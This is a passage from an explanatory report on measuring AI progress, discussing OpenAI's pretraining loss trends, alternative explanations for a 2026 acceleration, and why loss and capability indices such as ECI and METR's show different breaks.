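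AI help isn't the only possible cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and benefited all at once from two years of human research and a store of unused computing power. Averaging the fall since February with the two slow years before it gives about 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the earlier slope rather than seven times (own calculation). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that pretraining barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. But he reports that an unreleased OpenAI model is further ahead of GPT-6.2, so the improvement hadn't stopped with the latest release.

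Loss also doesn't capture changes made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which lists this omission among the drawbacks of using loss to limit the pace of development.

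The loss and the benchmark indices therefore show different breaks. The ECI began rising faster in 2024, while OpenAI's pretraining was barely improving, and the loss began falling faster in 2026. The 2026 break doesn't appear in the ECI or in METR's own index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis for this mismatch, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, and a better base model may gain less from the extra length.
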